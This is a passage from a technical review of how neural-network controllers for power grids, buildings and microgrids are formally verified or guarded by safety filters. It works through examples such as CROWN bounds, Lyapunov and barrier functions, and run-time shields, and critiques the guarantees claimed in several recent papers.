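The answer is exact, but computing it can take far too long. The problem is NP-hard, and every known method takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the neural network in the worst case. A network with three layers of 250 neurons has up to $2^{750}$ on/off patterns, although a solver can usually rule out most of them. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) used mixed-integer search on neural networks that predict generator settings for power grids, and found that the worst-case violations could be substantial. The full alternating-current equations are quadratic, which makes the search much harder. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural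 Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) cites an earlier attempt on a grid with only 39 buses (the nodes where lines, generators and loads connect), in which the solver had not found the worst line overload after five hours.

### Bounds and splitting

Bound propagation is faster than searching for the exact worst case because it only calculates a range guaranteed to contain every possible output. The property holds if this range lies entirely outside the forbidden set and fails if it lies entirely inside. If only part of the range is in the forbidden set, the result is "unknown".

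A network with two neurons is enough to show how this works. Let $x$ lie between 0 and 1, let

$$y = \text{ReLU}(2x) - \text{ReLU}(x)$$

and suppose the engineer wants to prove that $y \le 1.5$. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 2, and the second's between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic combines the extremes without asking whether they can occur together, so it gives a range from $0-1=-1$ to $2-0=2$. But the first neuron outputs 2 only when $x=1$, and the second outputs 0 only when $x=0$. In fact $y$ always equals $x$ here, so its true range is 0 to 1.

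Splitting the input range at 0.5 and repeating the calculation on each half removes part of the error.

| Range of $x$ | ReLU(2x) | ReLU(x) | Interval bounds on $y$ | True range of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1 |

The output $y$ cannot exceed 1.5 on either half, which completes the proof. With $n$ equal pieces the upper bound is $1 + 1/n$, so proving $y \le 1.1$ takes ten pieces, and no finite number of pieces proves $y \le 1$. Checking ten pieces takes little computation for one input, but a controller with 84 inputs would need $10^{84}$ boxes if the verifier split every input into ten.

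A method called CROWN gets much tighter bounds by passing straight-line functions of the input through the network in place of plain numbers. On the range from 0 to 1, both neurons are on, so it finds $y = 2x - x = x$ and needs no split. It loses precision only where a neuron could be on or off. Suppose $x$ can range from −1 to 1. The verifier then encloses each neuron between two lines. If $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$, the line $u(z-l)/(u-l)$ is never below $\text{ReLU}(z)$, and the line $\alpha z$ is never above it for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In the example this gives $\text{ReLU}(2x) \le x+1$ and $\text{ReLU}(x) \ge \alpha x$, so

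$$y \le 1 + (1-\alpha)x$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the upper bound on $y$ is 2, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is 1, which is exact. The version called α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically. But the same approach gives the lower bound $y \ge 2\alpha x - (x+1)/2$, and even the best slope, $\alpha = 1/4$, gives only $y \ge -0.5$, though the true minimum is 0. The next version, β-CROWN, can treat a neuron's on and off states as separate cases. Here both neurons are off when $x$ is negative, so $y=0$, and both are on when $x$ is positive, so $y=x$. The bounds are then exact in each case.

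The combined tool, α,β-CROWN, repeats such splits until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time. It won the 2026 verification competition, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). In the main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network in that track had 138 million parameters, but it classifies images, and some of the properties to be verified let only one pixel vary. A small control network with a wide input range can be harder to verify.

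Verification programs contain bugs too. Eight of the thirteen tools in the competition returned at least one incorrect result or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such result, and another tool had 955, partly because of a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. The second-place tool had none recorded, although its developers had generated it with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. A false proof can also go unnoticed, because the organisers can detect it only if some tool finds a counterexample or they already know the answer. They hope eventually to require every tool to supply its proof, which a second program could check.

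Rounding causes a subtler problem because many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, while a deployed network computes with rounded ones. In 2026 the organisers had to create a separate category for counterexamples that violated a property only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$. An engineer can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter limit than the plant needs.

### From one decision to a sequence

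A proof about single decisions says little about where a hundred permitted decisions lead. A controller can keep every discharge within a battery's power rating and still empty the battery before a storm. To rule this out, the verifier needs a model $F$ of the plant as well as the policy $\pi$. Starting from a set of initial states $\mathcal{X}_0$, it calculates a set that contains every state the plant could reach after each step:

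$$\mathcal{X}_{t+1} \supseteq \{F(x, \pi(x), w) : x \in \mathcal{X}_t,\ w \in \mathcal{W}\}$$

where $w$ is a disturbance, such as the weather, from a set $\mathcal{W}$. The controller is safe for $T$ steps if none of the sets up to $\mathcal{X}_T$ contains an unsafe state.

Overestimates in these sets compound from one step to the next. Suppose a room's temperature differs from its setpoint by $e$, the controller commands a correction $u = -0.5e$, and the next error is $e + u$. The error halves at each step. Interval arithmetic treats $e$ and $u$ as unrelated, so an error between −1 and 1 °C and a correction between −0.5 and 0.5 °C give a next error between −1.5 and 1.5 °C. After ten steps the calculated bound is about 58 °C, while the true error is below 0.001 °C. Straight-line bounds give the exact range in this example. With a real network and a nonlinear plant, some overestimate remains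 at every step, and the next step starts from the enlarged set. Verifiers can split the sets to reduce the overestimate, but the computation required also grows with the horizon.

An engineer can avoid the long calculation by finding a set of states that the plant never leaves. If every state in the set leads to a state in the set after one step, a plant that starts there stays there. Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates are ways to find such sets and prove that the plant stays in them. The 2026 competition included twelve problems of this type, each with the plant model, the policy and a learned certificate combined in one network. Three tools settled all twelve, but the plants had only two to six state variables.

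Some requirements concern the order of events, and engineers can write them in temporal logic. Linear temporal logic has operators for "always" ($\mathbf{G}$) and "eventually" ($\mathbf{F}$). The requirement that a battery must recharge whenever it runs low becomes

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{low} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\ \text{recharged})$$

The verifier turns the formula into a small automaton that tracks whether a recharge is still due, and pairs each of its states with each state of the plant. The formula as written sets no deadline, so it would allow the battery to recharge ten years later. Adding a six-hour deadline, checked every 15 minutes, requires a counter with 25 values. If 100 batteries each need a counter, the counters alone have $25^{100}$ combinations, more than $10^{139}$. Marzari and colleagues warn that this kind of growth makes exact verification intractable for large systems and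 long horizons.

### Settling for a probability

When a worst-case proof isn't feasible, an engineer can try to bound the chance of a violation. The simplest way is to sample operating conditions at random. If the chance of a violation is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent samples is $(1-p)^n$, which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds roughly $3/n$. After 5,000 samples without a violation, the engineer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 0.06%. But a controller that acts every quarter of an hour makes 35,040 decisions a year, so a violation rate just under this bound would still mean about 21 violations a year. The bound also holds only for conditions like those sampled, so samples drawn from an ordinary year would not cover an event like Winter Storm Uri.

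More refined methods combine sampling with bounds. Marzari and colleagues describe one, PT-LiRPA, which bounds the probability of an unsafe action within a region of inputs without assuming a particular noise model. Other methods map the region where a policy fails, so engineers know where to retrain it or hand over to the fallback controller. Exact mapping took 6,352 seconds for one aircraft collision-avoidance network. A probabilistic method mapped 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. This partial map is useful for debugging, but it omits nearly a tenth of the unsafe region.

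Several open problems listed in the survey matter directly for infrastructure. Most closed-loop methods assume that the plant's dynamics are known or well approximated, but real plants drift and differ from their models. Multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks, so claims about how well these methods scale are hard to compare. The survey's step-wise comparison used small networks for aircraft and simple control games.

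Controllers that infer unmeasured quantities from recent history often use recurrent networks, which carry an internal memory from one step to the next. A verifier must work out which memories a real history could produce. Standard methods also include impossible ones, which can cause false alarms. If many devices each run their own policy, a verifier can check them separately, but Marzari and colleagues leave open when such checks are enough for the whole group. Separate checks are not enough for feeder voltage, because it depends on all the batteries together.

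### A certified heating controller

In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) made a rare attempt to certify a learned building controller in closed loop. Using a simulated group of houses in Morocco, they trained a policy with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. Every ten minutes, the policy reads 84 values and chooses heating and cooling setpoints for eight zones. They tried to certify that all eight temperatures stay between 20 and 26 °C indefinitely.

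Their method relies on Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving its input by a distance $d$ never moves its output by more than $L\,d$. Multiplying the norms of a network's layers gives a crude constant, but this ignores how the layers interact. For the two-neuron example above, the product is $\sqrt{5}\times\sqrt{2} \approx 3.2$, while the true constant is 1. Ziadi and colleagues used a more precise optimisation method and got 8.3 for their policy, compared with 19.8 from the product.

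The argument then runs from recorded states to unrecorded ones. Suppose the simulator has recorded what happens next from many states. Any new state should lie close to a recorded one, so its outcome should also lie close to the recorded outcome. The largest possible difference between the two outcomes is the buffer

$$r = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + a_3 L\,d_3 + a_4 d_4$$

Here $d_1$ to $d_4$ are the greatest distances to a recorded case, measured in zone temperatures, the other state variables, the full state and disturbances, respectively. $L$ is the policy's Lipschitz constant. The factor $a_3$ describes how strongly the next temperatures react to a change in setpoints, and the other factors describe how strongly they react to changes in zone temperatures, the other state variables and disturbances. The terms came to 0.372, 0.277, 0.332 and 0.016 °C, for a total of 0.997 °C. If every recorded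 outcome lies at least that far inside the comfort band, no new state can lead out of it.

The comfort band extends 3 °C either side of its midpoint. The reported safety margin, $3 - 0.997 = 2.003$ °C, is the amount by which the buffer could grow before no temperature in the band could satisfy the condition. It does not mean that the rooms stay 2 °C away from the limits.

The theorem is valid, but its conditions are doubtful here. EnergyPlus, the building simulator, does not provide Lipschitz constants, so Ziadi and colleagues estimated them from the steepest changes in the recorded data. The steepest change in a sample can easily be smaller than the steepest one possible. If the true constants were about three times the estimates, the margin would disappear.

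Data coverage is a bigger problem. The theorem requires a recorded state near every possible state in the operating region, but Ziadi and colleagues measured the largest distance between any recorded state and its nearest recorded neighbour. Records at every hundredth of a degree from 22 to 23 °C would score 0.01 °C on this measure, even though a room at 20.5 °C is 1.5 °C from the nearest record. The theorem's conditions also conflict when the data come from one continuous run. Each outcome becomes the next recorded state, so if all outcomes stay a degree inside the band, no later record comes from near its edge, where the theorem also requires data. Runs that start near the edge could fill this gap. The paper also reports only that temperatures stayed between 20 and 26 °C, whereas the theorem requires outcomes between about 21 and 25 °C.

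The certificate is therefore better evidence that small departures from the recorded conditions are harmless than that the rooms can never leave the band. It also does not apply to the policies behind the paper's main performance figures. The policy that reduced comfort violations by 67% still had at least one zone outside the band in 15.4% of time steps. For certification, Ziadi and colleagues retrained it with 99% of the reward weight on comfort, because policies that gave more weight to energy were harder to certify. The policy that saved 27.6% of the energy was trained with a different algorithm, and they did not certify it.

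### Networks that set power flows

Grid operators solve a problem called AC optimal power flow to find the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand and keep voltages and line currents within limits. A neural network trained on solved examples can approximate the answer much faster. Giraud and colleagues built such networks for grids of 57 to 793 buses, with three hidden layers of 75 to 250 neurons. They set out to bound the worst constraint violation for any combination of loads between 60% and 100% of nominal.

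They built two kinds. One outputs generator settings, and a conventional solver then calculates the state of the grid. The other outputs the voltage at every bus, from which simple formulas give the currents and power flows. They trained each kind with and without an extra penalty, a CROWN bound on the worst violation over the whole range of loads. With the penalty, training reduced this proven limit as well as the errors in the examples.

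After training the networks, they applied the verifier α,β-CROWN. It can only test whether violations stay below a given threshold, so they ran it repeatedly in a binary search. A proof lowers the upper bound on violations, while a timeout leaves it unchanged, so the final bound is always valid but may be much too high. The table gives the voltage violations, in multiples of nominal voltage, for the networks that predict voltages.

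| Grid | Neurons per layer | Largest violation in 5,000 tests, ordinary training | Proven ceiling, ordinary training | Largest violation in 5,000 tests, with penalty | Proven ceiling, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 100 | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 100 | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300 buses | 150 | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 250 | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

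The true worst violation lies between the test result and the ceiling. For the 793-bus grid, the penalty lowered the ceiling from 53 times nominal voltage to 0.35 times, but the largest violation in the tests rose from 0.01 to 0.05. The new network is easier to bound, but it is not known whether its true worst case is also better, because most of the old ceiling may have come from loose bounds and a 300-second time limit. Even a ceiling of 0.35 is far too high for a grid whose voltages must stay within a few percent of nominal, and Giraud and colleagues accept that it may need to fall further before widespread use.

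Some of the results prove that a particular limit is never violated. On the 57-bus grid, the upper bound on line overloads fell from 10.96 to zero, so the network's predicted voltages never imply an overloaded line anywhere in the load range. On the 118-bus grid, the network that outputs generator settings never sets a generator voltage outside its limits.

The 2026 verification competition also included power-flow networks with 4,000 to 680,000 parameters and between 22 and 402 inputs. The 69 problems covered power balance, line limits, generator limits and voltage limits. The designers adjusted the size of the load changes and the permitted violation until a simple attack no longer found a counterexample. This makes the problems good tests of verifiers, but a proof shows only that violations stay below the chosen tolerance, which may be looser than a grid operator would accept.

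### What the proof is about

The neural network proven to keep every generator voltage within limits on the 118-bus grid still overloaded a line in the tests, by 0.13 in the paper's normalised units. This doesn't contradict the proof, which didn't cover line currents. The network outputs only generator settings, and the line currents come from a solver that repeats its calculation until it converges, which the verifier cannot analyse.

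Predicting every voltage lets the proof cover line currents, but the predicted voltages imply a demand at each bus that may differ from the actual demand. On the 793-bus grid, the network trained with the penalty matched on average only 84.9% of the active power demand at individual buses, compared with 89.5% for the ordinary network. A real grid would serve the actual demand and settle at different voltages, so a proof that the predicted voltages stay below a ceiling does not cover the real ones.

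A proof also covers only a chosen set of inputs. Loads between 60% and 100% of nominal include unusual combinations, such as one house at its minimum and all its neighbours at their maximum, so in this respect the proof is stricter than ordinary operation. But that range excludes a quiet night with demand at half of nominal, and a sunny afternoon when rooftop panels push a home's net demand below zero. Narrowing the set can make a proof easier without improving the controller. When Giraud and colleagues shrank the load range towards a single point, the ceilings for the networks that output generator settings fell to at most 5% of their original values. An operator relying on such a proof needs a monitor that detects when loads leave the proven range.

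The proof also holds only for the model of the plant. Giraud and colleagues calculate currents from a matrix that describes which lines are connected and how easily each conducts. If a breaker opens, the matrix changes and the proof no longer applies to the actual grid. Small modelling errors can matter too, because some lines amplify them. In one of their examples, an error of 0.01 in a predicted voltage produces an error of about 50 in a current, both in normalised units. Another competition benchmark replaced the equations of a small drone with a neural network trained to imitate them, to make the problem easier for verifiers. A stability proof for that system applies to the learned model, and someone still has to show how far the real drone's behaviour can differ from it.

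A proof can account for a hidden part of an objective only if an engineer has written down a requirement that stands in for it. If the battery company decides to limit hard cycling to a third of each day, an engineer can add a counter for it to the plant's state and use the verifier to check whether the fleet controller ever exceeds the limit. This check cannot establish whether a third is the right limit, or whether hard cycling is what wears these batteries out.

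## Controllers with guarantees built in or enforced at run time

A verifier examines a controller after training, and it may find a fault or run out of time. Engineers can also build a guarantee into the design. One approach restricts the controller's form so that training can produce only stable policies. Another puts a safety filter between the unchanged learned policy and the plant. Researchers have built both for electricity networks, but have tested the designs discussed here only in simulation.

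### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A Lyapunov function $V$ gives every state of the plant a number that works like a distance from the state $x^*$ where the plant should settle. It is zero at $x^*$ and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step until the plant arrives:

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ for } x \neq x^*, \qquad V(x_{t+1}) < V(x_t) \ \text{ for } x_t \neq x^*$$

If a room's temperature error $e$ halves at each step, then $V = e^2$ is a Lyapunov function, because it falls to a quarter of its previous value each time. The engineer has to check only one step from each state to show that the error keeps shrinking at all later steps.

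A barrier function $h$ is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The controller has to satisfy

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x_t)$$

for some fixed $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If $h$ starts at or above zero, it can then never become negative. Suppose a home battery holds 10 kWh more than the reserve its owner needs, $h$ is that surplus, and $\alpha = 0.2$. The controller may discharge at most 2 kWh in the first step and 1.6 kWh in the second, so it slows down as it approaches the reserve and never crosses it.

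The two functions are used to prove different things. A pendulum with friction loses energy until it comes to rest, but it may hit something while it is still swinging. Similarly, a stable grid controller can let the frequency drop too far before bringing it back to normal.

### Stable by construction

The frequency of a power grid falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds demand. Conventional generators respond with a droop rule, which changes their power output in proportion to the frequency error. Batteries and solar panels connect through inverters, electronic devices that can follow almost any response curve, so a neural network could learn a better one. Inverters apply these curves in fast local control loops rather than through supervisory control, and a badly shaped curve can make the whole grid oscillate.

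Cui (2024), in *Structured Control and Learning for Sustainable Power Systems*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Baosen Zhang, worked out which curves are safe to learn. At each bus $i$, an inverter measures the local frequency deviation $\omega_i$ and reduces its power by $u_i(\omega_i)$. The Lyapunov function resembles the energy of a mechanical system. It adds a kinetic term for the spinning generators, a potential term for the angles between them, and a small correction. Without the correction, it changes at the rate

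$$\dot V = -\sum_i D_i(\omega_i-\omega^*)^2 \;-\; \sum_i (\omega_i-\omega^*)\big(u_i(\omega_i)-u_i(\omega^*)\big)$$

where $D_i$ is the natural damping at bus $i$ and $\omega^*$ is the common deviation at which the grid settles. The first sum always removes energy. The second never adds any if each $u_i$ is an increasing function, because both brackets then have the same sign. The correction is there because the energy stops falling for an instant whenever all the frequencies equal $\omega^*$ while the angles are still wrong.

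The condition on the curve does not depend on inertia or the strength of any line, so the same controller stays stable when these change. Cui builds this condition into the network. Each neuron switches on at its own frequency threshold and adds to or subtracts from the slope of the curve, and the form of the weights keeps the total slope from ever being negative. Training can therefore produce any curve that meets the condition, but never an unstable one.

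The theorem assumes lines without losses, voltages fixed at nominal, a steady state that the lines can support, and angle differences of less than 90° between connected buses. Cui claims that the grid recovers from any starting point within this angle limit, whatever the frequencies, but the proof covers only starting points with too little energy to reach the limit. Two generators that start 89° apart and are separating quickly can pass 90° before they slow down, and beyond that point $V$ is no longer guaranteed to keep falling. Local distribution networks lose appreciable power in their lines, so Cui analyzed them separately, and that analysis requires a minimum amount of damping.

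Cui tested the design on a simulated 39-bus grid with ten generators, using a more detailed generator model than the one in the proof. The learned curves lowered the cost function, which combines frequency deviations and control effort, by about 11% compared with the best straight-line droop. Good training results are poor evidence of stability, because a neural network without the restriction also converged in training but produced large, unstable oscillations in testing. Its training runs had lasted two simulated seconds.

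Voltage control needs an upper limit on the slope as well, because an inverter that reacts too strongly overshoots. Inverters can move the voltage with reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without delivering energy. Let $\hat v$ be the list of voltage deviations and $X$ the matrix that describes how reactive power at each bus affects voltage at every bus. Each round of control gives

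$$\hat v_{t+1} = \hat v_t - X\,u(\hat v_t)$$

With one bus and $X = 0.1$, a straight-line controller of slope $s$ multiplies the deviation by $1 - 0.1s$ at each step. A slope of 5 shrinks a deviation of 0.04 to 0.02 and then to 0.01. A slope of 25 turns it into −0.06 and then 0.09. The controller is stable for slopes between 0 and $2/X = 20$.

For a whole network, Cui proves that voltages return to nominal when they start close to it if every curve passes through zero with a slope between 0 and $k_i$, and the matrix $2X^{-1} - \text{diag}(k)$ has only positive eigenvalues. The limits depend on each other because each inverter affects its neighbours' voltages. In a small example from the thesis with two controlled buses, a common limit would be about 2.0. Choosing the limits separately, with equal weight on each bus, gives about 7.3 and 1.5 and makes the region of permitted slopes 2.8 times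 as large. In simulation, the objective being minimised was about 18% lower with the learned controllers with separate limits than with the best linear controllers.

This proof assumes a linear model of the network, a known $X$, and steady active power (the power that delivers energy) while the inverters adjust. Cui states explicitly that safety here means stability. If a passing cloud suddenly cuts solar output, the voltage can still leave its permitted range before the controllers bring it back.

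*Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a small grid with diesel generators and wind turbines. After a sudden loss of power, a turbine can supply the grid with energy from its spinning rotor for a few seconds. An offline optimiser, given the size of each disturbance, first calculates the least support that keeps the frequency above its limit. A neural network then learns to imitate the optimiser from four measured quantities, without the disturbance as an input.

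The method guarantees stability using $V = x^\top P x$, with the matrix $P$ found while training the network. Each neuron's output lies between two straight lines through the origin, which serve much the same purpose as the lines in bound propagation. The condition on $P$ makes $V$ fall for every function between those lines, including the actual network. Training alternates between imitating the optimiser and restoring this condition until the results of the two steps agree within a tolerance. In a simpler experiment without a stability constraint, a linear controller kept the first dip in frequency within the limit, but the frequency then began to diverge.

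The proof assumes a linear model with four state variables and covers only stability. The controller keeps to the frequency limit only as well as it imitates the optimiser, and some simulated trajectories crossed the limit slightly. These crossings are predictable because the optimiser uses as little wind energy as it can, so its trajectories run along the limit and a small imitation error is enough to cross it. Kamal and colleagues suggest training with a stricter limit, and note that relays rarely cut off customers for such brief dips. In a detailed nonlinear simulation, a 0.75 MW disturbance took the frequency down to about 59.35 Hz without the controller and about 59.5 Hz, the limit, with it. The controller in that simulation also set small commands to zero, which the stability proof does not include.

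### Checking each command

A safety filter deals with the limit directly. Suppose the voltage on the street's feeder, as a multiple of nominal, is

$$v = 1.02 + 0.01\,p$$

where $p$ is the power the home batteries send into the feeder, in units of 10 kW. The limit is 1.05, and the learned policy proposes $p = 5$. The filter works in up to four steps:

1. It predicts the result of the proposed command, which is $1.02 + 0.05 = 1.07$.
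2. It compares the prediction with the limit and finds that 1.07 is too high.
3. It projects the command, which means that it picks the nearest allowed one. Here that is $p = 3$, which gives exactly 1.05.
4. If no command is allowed, it switches to a fallback chosen in advance.

The last step matters when something other than the controller has pushed the plant further than the controller can correct. For example, if rooftop solar would raise the voltage to 1.08 without the batteries, and the batteries can absorb at most 2 units, they can lower it only to 1.06, which is still too high. The fallback might be to charge the batteries at full power and switch off some of the solar panels.

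The filter can allow unsafe actions when its inputs are wrong. Suppose the voltage sensor reads 0.005 too low, so the true voltage without the batteries is 1.025 when the filter receives a reading of 1.02. The filter still allows $p = 3$, and the true voltage rises to 1.055. An engineer can correct for this by adding a margin, so that the filter keeps its predictions at or below 1.045. The filter then caps $p$ at 2.5, and the true voltage is $1.025 + 0.025 = 1.05$. This margin covers only the sensor error. If each unit of power also raises the voltage by 0.012 instead of 0.01, the true voltage is again 1.055. The error in falsified readings can exceed any margin chosen for ordinary sensor error.

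### Filters that look one step ahead

The voltage regulator of Chen, Shi and colleagues, in *SAVER*, is close to the feeder example but handles many buses at once. At each control step it solves

$$\min_q \ \tfrac12\lVert q - \pi(s)\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \underline v \,\le\, Rp + Xq + v_0 \,\le\, \bar v$$

where $\pi(s)$ is the reactive power that the learned policy proposes, $q$ is what the inverters deliver, $p$ is the active power at each bus and $v_0$ is the voltage at the head of the feeder. The matrices $R$ and $X$ describe the lines. The problem is small and convex, and policy and filter together took about 0.02 seconds on a laptop, while the inverters adjust every six seconds.

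On a simulated 13-bus feeder with real load data, the unfiltered policy put voltages outside the 5% limits in 10.82% of cases, compared with 0.01% for the filtered policy. The filtered policy used about 19% more reactive power than the unfiltered one, but less than a conventional linear controller, which broke the limits in 9.96% of cases. The 14,420 test samples cover about one day at six-second intervals, so they contain few rare conditions. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to the filter's linear model or to moments when no allowed command existed. They assume the operator knows $R$ and $X$, and leave adding a margin for errors in them to future work.

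A filter that looks only one step ahead can also lead the plant into a trap, a permitted state from which every next command breaks a limit. Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, rule this out by calculating in advance a set $S$ of states within the limits. From any state in $S$, at least one command keeps the plant in $S$ whatever disturbance comes next. The filter then allows only the commands

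$$\Omega(x) = \{u \in U : Ax + Bu + Ed \in S \ \text{ for all } d \in D\}$$

where $U$ contains the commands the equipment can carry out and $D$ the possible disturbances. Since $\Omega(x)$ is never empty inside $S$, the filter always has a permitted command. Staying in $S$ has the same effect here as keeping a barrier function above zero.

Their filter rescales the policy's output instead of projecting it. The neural network outputs a number between −1 and 1, and the filter scales this number to fit the allowed range around a simple linear controller's command. If that command is 1 and the allowed range is 0 to 3, an output of 0.5 becomes $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$, and an output of −0.5 becomes $1 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. Rescaling needs no optimisation at run time, and the training algorithm can calculate how changes to the network affect the final command.

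The theorem requires a linear model, disturbances that stay within known bounds, and exact knowledge of the state. An engineer can treat modelling errors as extra disturbances, which makes $S$ smaller. On a simulated 9-bus grid, the filtered policy kept generator angles within 0.1 radians in both training and testing, and had a lower cost than the linear controller with the same guarantee. A policy constrained only by a penalty for violations stayed within the limit by the end of training but exceeded it in testing.

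Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a controller without such a set, also on simulated grids. Its high-level policy learned to choose from a short list of switching actions, each of which either disconnects one line or does nothing. Before each action, a filter simulates one step and blocks the action if it would load any line beyond its thermal limit, in which case the controller does nothing. The table gives averages per run for a small grid that loses a line and for a larger grid on which the policy had not trained. A loading above 1 means a line is overloaded.

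| Grid | Controller | Steps survived, out of 200 | Peak line loading | Vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, after losing a line | Single-level policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Small, after losing a line | Single-level policy with filter | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Small, after losing a line | Hierarchical policy with filter | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large | Single-level policy | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Large | Filter without hierarchy | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
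| Large | Hierarchical policy without filter | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Large | Hierarchical policy with filter | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

The second row contradicts Malik's description of safety as an invariant that holds however good the policy is. With the filter on, the average peak loading was still 14% over the limit, probably because the fallback is to do nothing, which does not relieve a line that the outage has already overloaded. On the large grid, the single-level policy without any filter did almost as well as the full system, so that test gives little evidence of what the filter adds. The paper is a single-author preprint that still contains placeholder text and describes the replacement action in two incompatible ways, so its numbers need replication.

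The veto counts are still useful because they show how often the policy proposes unsafe commands. On the small grid, the filter overruled the single-level policy about once every seven steps. An operator who counts only violations would miss this and depend entirely on the filter's model without knowing it.

### A filter for a remote microgrid

*Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids* (Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues, 2026), written partly by researchers at the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec, presents the most realistic of these filters. It is designed for a simulated village with no connection to the main grid. The village has a wind turbine, a battery and two diesel generators, and the simulation uses a year of demand and wind records from real sites. Every minute, the learned policy decides how hard to charge or discharge the battery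 and whether to start or stop a generator.

The rules are the kind that utilities write. The battery must stay between 10% and 90% full. A generator needs three minutes to warm up and five to cool down, must run for at least 30 minutes once started, and may average no more than 70% of its rated power over 48 hours. Both generators must run at the same percentage of their capacity. Supply must always match demand. A single filter enforcing all these rules would be hard to design and harder to audit, so Nekoei and colleagues gave each device its own small filter and put filters for groups of devices above these. Each filter includes a simulation of the equipment below it, so a higher filter can predict which commands the lower ones would change.

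The hardest rule to enforce is the balance of supply and demand, because a generator that has just shut down cannot supply power for several minutes. Before a generator starts or stops, the top filter simulates the next nine minutes. It assumes that the policy discharges the battery at full power, while demand rises and wind falls at the fastest rates on record. If the fallback plan of starting the generators would still leave the village short of power, the filter replaces the command with the closest one from which the system can recover. A second simulation, with steady wind and demand, checks that the fallback plan would not normally need the emergency reserves.

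Across 100 simulated days, the learned policy with these filters used 24% less fuel than a rule the industry currently uses, with similar battery wear, and violated no constraints. The guarantee depends on accurate simulations of the equipment, and in the experiment the filters received the exact state of every device. Nekoei and colleagues suggest conservative bounds where the simulations are imperfect. The guarantee also depends on conditions staying within historical extremes, so a gust that dies away faster than any on record could still leave the village short of power.

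### Whether filters are too cautious

A filter designed for the worst case will sometimes block a harmless command. Margins make this worse because they add up. On the feeder, suppose the engineer allows 0.005 for the sensor, 0.005 for the model and 0.01 for a sudden change in the neighbours' demand. The filter must then keep its predictions below 1.03, which caps $p$ at 1 when 3 would usually be fine. The three errors may almost never occur together, but a worst-case guarantee must cover the case where they do.

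In the microgrid experiment, Nekoei and colleagues also trained policies without the nine-minute check and penalised them whenever supply fell short. These policies kept the generators running longer, used more fuel and still sometimes left demand unmet. A method that adjusts the penalties automatically avoided shortfalls but also used more fuel than the filtered policy. Penalising the policy each time the filter intervened also made it more conservative, whereas a policy trained with a filter but without this penalty can operate close to the limit.

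This shows that a filter can be less cautious than a penalty. It does not show how much the filter's own worst-case assumptions reduce performance, since nobody compared it with a looser filter that was still adequate. An operator can often recover some of the lost performance by buying a better sensor or measuring the lines, because each reduces a margin. The operator can also accept a small probability of violation instead of a worst-case guarantee, if the plant can briefly exceed the limit without damage.

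### Limits that nobody measures

Better sensors do not help with aims that are missing from the list of constraints. In the microgrid experiment, one comparison policy always tried to stop the generators and discharge the battery as hard as possible. It ran behind the same filters as the others and broke no rule. It used little fuel but wore the battery out quickly, which the rules allowed because they limit how full the battery is, not how often it cycles.

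The word "nearest" in a filter's design can also settle a question that nobody meant to ask. Suppose the street has two homes, and power from the one at the far end of the feeder raises the voltage twice as much:

$$v = 1.02 + 0.01\,p_1 + 0.02\,p_2$$

If the policy proposes 2 units from each home, the voltage would be 1.08. The nearest allowed command is $p_1 = 1.4$ and $p_2 = 0.8$, so the far home loses 1.2 units of sales and the near one loses 0.6. The filter would impose this split every sunny afternoon. Cutting both homes to 1 unit also satisfies the limit and treats them equally, at a total loss of 2 units instead of 1.8. An engineer can easily program either rule, but someone first has to notice that the choice affects fairness.

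One option is to put such aims in the reward instead of the filter. Nekoei and colleagues include battery wear in the reward, with a weight that the utility can adjust to balance fuel use against wear. The filter adds no protection if the wear model is wrong.

A stronger reply is that a filter can limit a hidden harm without measuring it, as long as it can measure the action that causes the harm. On the battery street, a filter could use a clock to enforce the earlier cap on aggressive use, whatever the learned policy proposes. The same filter could keep a larger reserve at the house with medical equipment, once the installer tells the company which house it is.

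## Simulation experiments on stress, wrong objectives and interacting controllers

Nearly all the evidence about learned grid controllers comes from simulators, where failures during training do no damage. Simulators also let researchers test two controllers on the same storm, produce rare events on demand, and record quantities that plant instruments don't measure.

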